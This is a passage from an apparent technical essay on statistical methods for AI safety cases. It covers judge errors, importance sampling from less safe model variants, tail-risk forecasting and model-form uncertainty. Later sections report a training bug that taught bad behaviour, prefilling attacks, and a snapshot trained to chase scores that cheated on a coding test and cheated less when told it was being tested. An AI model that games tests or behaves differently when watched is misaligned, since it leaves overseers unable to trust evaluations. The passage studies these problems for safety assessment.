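Suppose a tester samples 100 prompts 100 times each, and ρ is 0.1. The 10,000 answers then count as 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 10,000 / 10.9, or roughly 917 tests. Sampling each prompt 1,000 times would raise that only to 991, because each prompt can count as at most 1/ρ tests, which here is ten. The tester would do better to spread the original 10,000 answers over 1,000 prompts, where they would count as 5,263 tests.

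A correlation of 0.1 is not an especially pessimistic assumption. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study unrelated to safety that looks at which people AI models mention by name, measured a correlation of 0.258. At that level, its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent answers would have.

Kaur warns against putting the n_eff of 917 into the rule of three, because the formula for n_eff corrects the variance of an average, and Clopper-Pearson requires a real count of independent tests. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure probability. With ρ = 0.1 and no failures, this model gives an upper bound of about 0.13%. The rule of three with 917 gives 0.33%, which is too cautious in this case, while 10,000 independent tests would give 0.03%. The 10,000 answers therefore give the same bound as about 2,300 independent ones.

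A tester can't estimate the correlation ρ from a run in which every answer passed, because there are no failures that could cluster. The tester has to take ρ from other tests or assume a high value. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related questions, don't help either, because with no failures the standard error is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared ways of calculating intervals for grouped questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should have.

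Kher and colleagues try to reduce the cost of testing by sampling the most answers for the prompts whose results are least certain. On tests of AI agents, this needed over 40% fewer answers than sampling every prompt equally. It saved almost nothing on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the AI model responded to nearly all the prompts in the same way, which is unfortunately the situation most like a safety case.

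A red-team expert who sends a hundred probes, each a reaction to the last reply, has run one test by Kaur's count, and an independent repeat means starting again with a different person. One such test can still be strong evidence. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe AI models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to lower the odds as much. But someone has to measure the 90% and the 10% on reference AI models, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such figures.

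### When the judge makes mistakes

Nobody reads 40,000 answers if a program can do it, so most large evaluations use another AI model as the judge. Say the judge catches a fraction TPR (true positive rate) of the real failures and wrongly flags a fraction FPR (false positive rate) of the harmless answers. The rate it reports is then

reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

Missed failures make the bound too low. If a judge that never raises a false alarm passes all 3,000 answers, the tests bound TPR × p at 0.1%. To bound the failure probability p itself, the tester has to divide by TPR, the share of failures the judge catches. A judge that catches 80% of failures gives a bound of 0.125%, and one that catches 20% gives 0.5%. A 20% catch rate is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with roughly that rate on AI agents that handle transactions. If nobody has measured TPR,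 a clean run gives no bound on p, since a judge that never flags anything would produce the same result.

False alarms do the opposite damage, and they get worse as real failures get rarer. In a check of one judge against human graders, *SARSteer* (2025) reports that it wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. Now let that judge grade a system that fails once in 1,000 answers. It would report a failure rate of 13.8%, nearly all of it false. Rearranging the formula gives a correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

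p = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction is exact if the tester knows FPR exactly. But the tester can estimate FPR from 314 safe answers only to within about four percentage points either way, which is far too imprecise for detecting a failure rate of a tenth of a point.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into the test. People label a small set of answers to measure the judge's error rates, and the judge labels a large set. The system passes if the share of answers flagged by the judge is below a pass mark, which the method lowers to allow for uncertainty about those error rates. This keeps the chance of passing an unsafe system at a chosen level, such as 5%. With the SARSteer figures, 10,000 judged answers and a failure limit of 0.1%, the pass mark is about 10.5%. A perfectly safe system would almost certainly fail, because the judge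 flags 13.7% of harmless answers. The method suits more common failures, and the paper's main comparison uses a limit of 25%. For rare failures, it is more practical to have people re-check every answer the judge flags. That removes the false alarms, so the test only has to allow for failures the judge missed.

An automatic judge's measured error rate may not hold for the next test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected answers that AI models gave under attack and that one such judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. Human graders agreed in only 1,437 of 6,642 cases. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance on average, although earlier studies had found that such judges agree closely with people. Attacks produce strange text, and most validation sets contain very little of it.

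### Sampling from a less safe variant

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much testing a single answer per prompt can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. They first took one *greedy* answer to each request, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. Then they drew 10,000 answers to each request at random, according to the model's probabilities.

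| AI model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The percentages count requests, so one harmful answer in 10,000 is enough to put a request in the last column. This makes the column sensitive to false alarms. The judge was again StrongREJECT, though with a stricter cut-off than in the human audit. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, those errors alone would put about 63% of requests in the column. Its error rate can't have been that high throughout, because Olmo-3-7B scored 17.9%, but some of the 74.0% may still be error.

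Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it still says little about a failure with a probability of one in 100,000. Angell and colleagues therefore use *importance sampling*, an old technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from a variant of the AI model that fails much more often, then correct for having done so:

1. They build the less safe variant. Inside the AI model they find the direction in its internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it. The variant then refuses less.
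2. They keep the variant close to the original, by blending the two sets of word probabilities or by letting the original take over after the first few words.
3. They try different strengths of these adjustments on a tenth of the requests, and keep the setting that should give the steadiest estimates.
4. They sample answers from the variant, and the judge labels each one harmful or harmless.
5. They give each harmful answer a weight, the probability that the original would write it divided by the probability that the variant would. The sum of the weights, divided by the number of answers, is the estimate.

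With k answers x₁ to x_k, where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise:

estimate of p = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p_original(xᵢ) / p_variant(xᵢ)

Suppose the original gives one harmful answer in 10,000 and the variant gives one in ten, and the variant is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give any particular harmful answer. Among 500 answers from the variant, about 50 are harmful. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so the weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original's rate of one in 10,000. The same number of answers from the original would most likely have included no harmful ones.

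In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling to get matching results. The comparison is rough for the rarest failures because brute-force estimates of them are imprecise. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval of about 5 to 18 per 10,000.

The cheaper estimates also let Angell and colleagues test 25 rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer went from about one in a million to 19% when another AI model rephrased it. This is bad news for anyone who samples a few prompts very heavily. (The estimates can also feed forecasts for larger numbers of requests.)

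Importance sampling has a weakness for safety cases because it produces an estimate without a guaranteed upper bound. The estimate is right on average if the variant can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But if the variant hardly ever gives one kind of harmful answer that the original gives, a few hundred samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low without anything in the samples to show it. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single questions and on AI models that do not reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to reasoning and to longer conversations, but have not yet tried this.

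### Lower bounds that are certain

Nazeri and colleagues avoid sampling error by adding up probabilities directly. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its possible answers therefore form a tree, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. If three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5 lead to text that is already harmful, then at least one answer in 10,000 is harmful, whatever comes next.

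The whole tree is far too big to search, but the total probability of the harmful branches found so far is never more than the true failure probability, because searching further can only add to it. Nazeri and colleagues first search where harm seems likely, using a direction in the AI model's internal activity much like the one Angell and colleagues remove. If they guess wrong about where harm is likely, the search takes longer, but the total is still a valid lower bound.

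In one test, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open AI model, was asked for the best ways to rob a bank. At one setting, the search proved after generating 1,000 tokens that the chance of a harmful answer was at least 1.34 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers and could only show that the chance was between zero and 10%. One of the lower bounds for Phi-4 was 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴, which is correct but too low to be useful.

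Suppose a safety case claims that p is below one in a million for that request. The lower bound of 1.34 in a million refutes the claim. A claim that p is below one in 10,000 would be consistent with the bound, but so would a p of 50%, because the search hasn't shown where the unexplored branches lead. More searching can only raise the lower bound, so it can't help prove that p is low. That proof requires an upper bound, which means showing that most of the probability leads to harmless answers.

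*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's answer passes a safety check by keeping two running totals, one of the probability of answers that have passed and one of the probability of answers that have failed. The true probability of passing is at least the first total and at most 1 minus the second. In a test for toxic replies to 300 prompts, the method certified Qwen3-4B as safe on 142 and risky on 54, and left the rest undecided. "Safe" here means at most a 10% chance of a toxic reply, and replies were limited to 32 tokens, about two sentences. The number of possible answers grows very quickly with length, so anyone who needs an upper bound of one in 10,000 on full-length answers still has to sample, and accept a bound that holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

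### What access each method needs

| Method | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-run bound and Clopper-Pearson | upper and lower bounds at a stated confidence | the ability to send requests and read the answers |
| Correction for judge errors | a corrected rate or pass mark | the same, plus answers labelled by people |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | an estimate | the weights, to build the variant and compute the probabilities |
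| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | a certain lower bound | next-token probabilities, plus internal activity to guide the search |
| Two-sided tree search (Wadhwa and colleagues) | certain upper and lower bounds for short answers | next-token probabilities |

An outside tester with an ordinary account can use only the first two methods, and may soon lose access to those. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left commercial AI models out of its audit partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. The developer can use all five methods, but the last three work on the bare AI model, so their results describe the deployed system only if the tester adds the filters and other safeguards.

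## Extrapolating beyond the tests, and allowing for a wrong statistical model

Showing by counting failures that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. A developer can instead look for a pattern in a few thousand test results, assume that it continues, and extrapolate to a billion requests. But this requires assuming a shape for the pattern, and the developer can't use those tests to check whether that shape holds at the larger scale.

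### Forecasting the worst request

An AI model that refuses two harmful requests may be much closer to answering one than the other. Someone who repeated each request many times might get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries for the first and once in a billion for the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. They use it to forecast failures from tests in which nothing has failed yet:

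1. They draw test requests from the same source as the requests expected in deployment, and measure the elicitation probability p of each. The cheapest way is to pick one harmful sentence and compute the probability that the AI model writes exactly that. Repeated sampling comes closer to the real risk but costs more, though importance sampling can reduce the cost.
2. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Any score also converts back into a valid probability.
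3. They rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 requests, the highest score stands for roughly one request in 1,000, the second highest for two in 1,000, and so on. They plot the logarithm of that fraction, S, against the score, and fit a straight line to the ten highest: log S = aψ + b.
4. They extend the line to n requests by setting S to 1/n, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. They convert this score back into a probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

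The result is a forecast for the worst request among n. In a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of requests grows tenfold. A straight line on the plot means that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 for 10,000 requests, 1.78 for 100,000 and 1.19 for a million. The worst of a million requests would then get a harmful answer 6.5% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst of the 1,000 test requests.

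The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods and heatwaves. One of its theorems concerns the highest of many independent draws. If the distribution of that highest value settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, the shape belongs to one of three families. One of these, the Gumbel family, has a tail that is a straight line on this plot. To explain why AI models should belong to that family, Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with training, where a model's errors shrink predictably as computation grows. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the straight line has to be checked against data.

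### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests. For four of Anthropic's AI models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared these forecasts with those from a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

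| | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst request, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for how often requests pass a chosen danger level, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, and one of 2.4 is a factor of 250. The line is clearly better, and it errs less often in the dangerous direction. Increasing the number of test requests from 100 to 1,000 cut the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 powers of ten. The bell curve's error hardly changed, because its shape depends mostly on ordinary requests, which provide little information about extreme ones.

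A factor of 50 is still a large error, and the forecasts varied widely in accuracy. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

The method did better in a more realistic trial, in which the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that correct instructions would contain. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test request had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later request did, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time.

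A safety case cannot use such a forecast as an upper bound, since a third of the main forecasts were too low and none came with a margin of error. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. A developer who tested 1,000 requests and had to cover a billion requests from users would be extrapolating by a factor of a million.

Angell and colleagues removed one weakness by replacing the single harmful sentence with an estimate of the chance of any harmful answer. They used 30% of 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests to predict the worst of the other 70%, with good results. But this was an easy test, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

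### The same tests, two different risks

Both the straight line and the bell curve can fit the invented example above exactly. If the bell curve also has to pass through the two test results, the forecasts for the worst request are:

| Number of requests | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.72% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 2.2% |
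| 1 billion | 45% | 14% |

Suppose the safety case requires that no request among a million has more than a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer. The system fails if the tail is a straight line and passes if it is a bell curve, and the 1,000 tests can't show which it is. A confidence interval for a and b doesn't cover this model-form uncertainty, because it allows for a steeper or shallower line but not for a curve.

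Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the straight line forecasts badly. Using toxic prompts written by real users, they forecast the highest probability that an AI model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven AI models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they extrapolated only eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

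They trace the error to several sources. One is luck, since the ten highest scores in a small sample are partly accidental. With the usual way of placing points on the plot, luck tends to make the forecast too high. Another is curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the true scores climb faster than the line as requests get rarer, and too high if they climb more slowly. The forecast is also too low if deployment includes a rare kind of request that the tests lack. If one request in 100,000 uses some unusual jailbreak, a test of 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of including it, while a million requests from users would include about ten. No forecasting method can correct for this if the ordinary requests carry no information about the unusual ones.

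A small difference between test requests and real ones can matter too. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sources of requests can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the AI model until its tail follows the line. In a game where an AI model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But an AI model may learn to lower a particular score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this and found no such leaks in a sample of longer replies. They recommend always checking with measurements that the training didn't use.

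### A term for the error

Engineers who simulate bridges or aircraft have long had to work with equations that are wrong in places. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed estimating the error along with everything else. For a simulation whose settings are already fixed, *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) gives their approach as

observation = m(x) + δ(x) + ε

Here m(x) is the simulation's prediction under conditions x, and ε is random measurement noise. The *discrepancy* δ(x) is the systematic error, which may change with the conditions. Kennedy and O'Hagan assume in advance only that δ follows a fairly smooth curve. They represent this assumption with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The measurements then narrow down which curves are plausible, and adding δ to the prediction corrects it.

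A developer could treat a tail forecast the same way. Suppose it has results for 100,000 requests. It makes forecasts from 1,000 of them and finds that they are too low by a factor of about 2 at 10,000 requests and about 4 at 100,000. If this factor keeps doubling with each tenfold increase in requests, a forecast for ten million requests needs multiplying by about 16. If the factor levels off at 4, the forecast needs multiplying by only 4. The correction therefore depends on an assumption about how the error grows, just as the original forecast depended on an assumption about the shape of the tail, and the developer still has no data at ten million requests to test it.

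When the simulation has adjustable settings, the measurements also can't show how much of a mismatch comes from wrong settings and how much from wrong equations. If a measurement is 10, a prediction of 7 with a discrepancy of 3 fits as well as a prediction of 9 with a discrepancy of 1. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) notes that this can lead to unreasonable estimates of the settings. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) shows that the approach is more dependable for predicting measurements, where only the total matters. But beyond the tested conditions, the prediction and the discrepancy may change at different rates, and then the split matters too. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), earlier work by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed that the only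 way to reduce the bias in the settings is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand.

### Keeping chance and ignorance apart

*A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single probability combines. One is chance, as in the roll of a die. The other is the analyst's ignorance, which the framework represents as an interval, without assuming that any value inside it is more likely than another.

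An assistant might answer 100,000 requests a month, with a failure probability somewhere between one in a million and one in 100,000 per request. For several values in this interval, the analyst calculates the chances of no failures in a month, one failure, two and so on. Each value gives a curve, and the outermost curves enclose a *probability box*. In this example, the chance of a month without failures is between 37% and 90%, so the evidence doesn't support a safety case that requires at least 50%.

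An analyst who treated all values in the interval as equally likely would get a single answer of 60%, and the system would pass, even though no new evidence justifies the better result. Roy and Balch (2012) demonstrate the dangers of treating ignorance as chance in this way.

To include model-form uncertainty, Roy and Oberkampf first compare predictions with measurements. They plot the predicted and the measured results as cumulative curves, F and S, and calculate the area between them:

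d = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

If a simulation predicts that a beam will sag by exactly 4 mm, and four measurements give 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8 mm, the area is 0.5 mm. They repeat this under other conditions, fit a trend to the areas and extend it to the conditions of interest. The allowance for model-form uncertainty is the value on the trend (or zero, if the trend goes negative) plus a statistical margin. Suppose the simulation predicts 4.5 mm for a heavier load, the trend gives 0.8 mm and the margin is 0.3 mm. The allowance is then 1.1 mm, so the prediction becomes a range from 3.4 to 5.6 mm, and a beam that may sag by no more than 5 mm can't be approved on that evidence.

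The allowance is only as accurate as the trend, so this method also has to assume the trend's shape outside the tested range. Roy and Oberkampf list some kinds of model-form uncertainty that are difficult even to identify, including assumptions about whether the surroundings are normal or hostile and how people might misuse the system, and cases where data exist only for the system's parts. A public chatbot can easily have all three problems, since some users attack it, others misuse it, and its developer may have tested the AI model without the filters and tools around it.

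### Averages and sets of priors

An analyst who can't choose between rival statistical models can average them, giving each a weight that reflects how credible it is:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Averaging the answers from the straight line and the bell curve in the table above, with equal weights, gives 4.4% for the worst of a million requests. Usually a statistical model that fits the data badly gets less weight. Here both fit perfectly where there are data and disagree only where there are none, so the weights are a matter of judgement. The average also lies between the lowest and highest answers, so if every model is too optimistic, the average is too.

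Another source of doubt is the *prior*, the probability distribution describing what an analyst believes before seeing any tests. Priors matter most when nothing has failed. A common choice is the beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. After n clean tests, the average estimate of the failure probability is a/(a + b + n). With a = 1 and b = 1, which makes every failure probability equally likely, 3,000 clean tests give an estimate of one in 3,002. With a = 0.1 and the same b, which favours very low failure probabilities, they give about one in 30,000. More clean tests lower both estimates, but the first stays about ten times the second.

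A cautious analyst can therefore use a whole set of priors and report the range of results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, explain the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten. If a and b can each be anything from 1 to 3, the average estimate of the chance of heads runs from 0.29 to 0.43. (Their table prints 0.31 to 0.38, but their formula gives the wider range.)

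HIP-LLM sorts an AI model's tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for the others in the same domain because they share a typical success rate. The assessor uses four numbers to describe their prior beliefs about that rate and how closely the subdomains cluster around it, and gives an interval for each number. The method then calculates the results for combinations of values across those intervals and keeps the lowest and highest curves.

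HIP-LLM then weights each kind of task by how often users will ask for it. In the experiments, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of one set of reading questions correctly and 55.2% of a harder set. For users who asked nine easy questions for every hard one, its success rate would be 87%, and with the proportions reversed it would be 59%. The method also calculates the chance of completing a series of tasks without a failure. A model that succeeds on 90% of tasks has only a 35% chance of completing ten in a row.

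The intervals need to be chosen carefully. For an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest letting a run from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. The prior's average is a/(a + b), so these intervals also allow an average of 67% (a = 8, b = 4), which makes the set of priors wider than the assessor's belief. That error is safe here, but in another case the set could just as easily be too narrow.

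The set of priors allows for doubt about the assessor's starting beliefs, but the structure of the statistical model stays fixed. HIP-LLM treats every task as independent, with a fresh session each time, so it doesn't suit an agent that remembers earlier tasks. It also treats the domains as independent, so a failure in coding doesn't change the estimate for law. A single jailbreak that worked in both domains would violate that assumption, and widening the intervals wouldn't correct the problem.

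### When the argument itself is flawed

Suppose a report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. The argument is either sound or flawed, so a catastrophe must happen in one of those two situations, and the total probability is the sum:

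P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Each term is the probability of the situation multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe in that situation:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

For example, a safety case claims a risk of one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001099

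or about 1.1 in 100,000. This is 11 times the claimed risk, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer ran enough further tests to reduce the claimed risk to one in a billion, the total would fall only to 1 in 100,000. Halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total.

The correction matters only when the claimed risk is very small. A claimed risk of 10% would hardly change. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than claimed, but when a report claims a risk of one in a billion, almost any other value is higher.

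Serious flaws are not especially rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide possible flaws into errors in the theory, in the model built on it, and in the calculations. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model of the explosion left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

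Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle collider in Geneva, but they also examine an older collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had considered whether the Brookhaven collider could create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth, and put the chance below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, over a million times the bound they gave. The argument did have a gap, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, and if they had, nobody would be here to observe it. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the gap and repaired the argument. Their new bound on the risk was even lower.

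The formula also shows how reliable an argument has to be. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for a frontier AI system was a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. If the risk given a flaw is one in a thousand, the chance of a flaw has to be below one in 10,000 to meet that limit, even if a sound argument leaves no risk at all. Few single arguments about AI could plausibly be that reliable. A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, because both would have to fail. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments. The first was that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and natural ones would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago without harming it. If that was also wrong, the survival of dense stars showed that black holes would grow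 too slowly to matter.

The weakest part of the formula is the risk given a flaw, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest number to estimate. In the worked example, raising it from one in a thousand to one in a hundred raises the total to one in 10,000, and lowering it to one in 10,000 reduces the total to two in a million. The formula is therefore better at showing that a claimed risk is too low than at giving the right one. Ord and colleagues also apply it to their own estimate of one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the weighted average of the two is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

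### Failures that no candidate contains

A customer with flu asks the pharmacy's assistant about paracetamol tablets in the morning and, in the afternoon, about a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. Each answer recommends no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, so graders would pass both, but the customer could take nearly 8 grams by following both.

Every statistical model that the pharmacy has considered describes the chance that a single answer names a dangerous dose. The pharmacy would still be estimating that chance if it fitted a different tail, widened the interval for the failure probability, averaged the candidate models or tried many priors. None of these models covers harm from two answers that are each acceptable alone but dangerous together. A discrepancy term could account for such harm only if the pharmacy compared its predictions with actual poisonings, after some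 customers had already been harmed.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the term "ontological" uncertainty for gaps in a system's specification that come from conditions its designers did not or could not know about. The second term of the flawed-argument formula allows for such failures but doesn't help to find them. To find them, Ord and colleagues suggest splitting the assessment between two groups of experts. One group tries to estimate the risk objectively, while the other plays devil's advocate by trying to show that the danger is real. The groups then criticise each other's work over several rounds. A pharmacist in the second group would have a fair chance of thinking of the cold remedy.

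## How the deployed system comes to differ from the tested one

The pharmacy chain's claim spans March to August. In that time, the developer can train the AI model further, the company that runs it can compress it, and the chain's own staff can rewrite the assistant's system prompt.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to deployed AI systems into three layers. Some changes alter the weights, and others alter the system around them, including the system prompt, filters, tools and routing. The third layer is the surface, where, for example, a company's chatbot may run a different version from its *API*, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests. A change is *silent* if it materially affects what users see and the provider doesn't disclose it. Most rules for AI developers concern the weights, but many of the changes happen elsewhere. The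 first differences between the tested and deployed systems arise before release.

### Training that continues after the test

Anthropic reviews a new AI model before its staff start using it widely. As thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, the evidence for this review comes mostly or entirely from older snapshots of the model. Waiting for results on the newest snapshot would delay the work the company wants the model to do.

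A training fault described in the commentary suggests how much an early snapshot can differ from the released model. Anthropic trained its new model on a dataset in which an AI model behaves badly and then reports it. The aim was to teach the reporting, but a bug meant that the training also taught the bad behaviour. The resulting snapshot did worse on tests of harmlessness and flattery, and worst on *prefilling*, in which a tester writes harmful text into the AI model's side of the conversation and sees whether the model continues it. The snapshot did so about twice as often as Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model, had at a comparable point in training. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before it used the faulty dataset, and that run produced Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

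The doubling comes from comparing two different AI models, so the bug may not explain all of it. But a factor of two is enough to invalidate a safety case with a narrow margin. If the pharmacy's failure probability could be twice the upper bound from its tests, the bound would rise from one in 13,350 to about one in 6,700, and the claim of one in 10,000 would fail.

Here the released AI model was safer than the early snapshot, but later training can also make a model less safe. Anthropic experimentally trained an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, and it then cheated more on a coding test. It cheated significantly less when the instructions described the exercise as a test for cheating, though that description had made no significant difference before the training. The trained snapshot still looked well behaved in settings without a score or grader, so a developer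 who compared the snapshots from before and after training only in those settings would have missed the change.

### Variants with the refusals removed

A tester has to get past an AI model's refusals to find out whether it can help someone make a weapon. Developers therefore often test capabilities on a variant that refuses less and that they don't intend to release. Outside testers may get such variants too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, some organisations test pre-release Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards, while generally released models come with classifiers.

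These variants can behave very differently from the original, which is why Angell and colleagues could use them to sample rare harmful answers more efficiently.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, its report on the model's abilities and safety, includes results from several versions of the model. Abraham and Bucknall note that, according to the card, Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some scores for dangerous abilities are the highest among several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards.

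Suppose three snapshots of a model solve 40%, 55% and 48% of a set of virology problems, and the developer releases the third but reports 55%. Reporting the highest score is a sensible precaution in an inability argument, because the released snapshot may have abilities the test didn't bring out. But 55% would be a poor baseline for judging the next release. If the next snapshot also scored 55%, the developer might conclude that nothing had changed, when the score had risen by seven points. Even the highest score could be too low if the developer tested variants trained not to refuse and that extra training damaged their abilities.

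A score from a model variant that doesn't refuse requests doesn't measure how often the deployed system would refuse, so a safety case that relies on safeguards needs separate tests with the safeguards running.

### Compression to lower precision

The company that runs a finished AI model can save memory and money by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called *quantization*. Sixteen bits can distinguish about 65,000 values, while four bits can distinguish only 16. Low-precision formats recover some of the lost range by letting groups of weights share a scale factor, but the rounding still alters the model's calculations slightly.

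Customers often can't tell what numerical precision a model is running at. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI, a company that runs other developers' AI models, serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a four-bit format, and that Groq serves the same weights at a precision it doesn't disclose. They did not measure how precision affects the model's answers.

A slight change matters more for a rare failure than for ordinary answers. Take an AI model that refuses a harmful request 99.994% of the time and complies 0.006% of the time, or about once in 16,700 tries. If rounding doubles the chance of complying, the AI model still refuses 99.988% of the time, and a test with a few hundred requests would probably show no difference. But the failure rate is now one in 8,300, which breaks a limit of one in 10,000. Even with 40,000 answers from each version, the tester should expect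 only two or three failures before compression and about five after it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. (These figures are invented, and compression might equally well halve the failure rate.)

It is therefore much easier to test the compressed version directly than to show that compression made no difference.

### New prompts, filters, tools and routes

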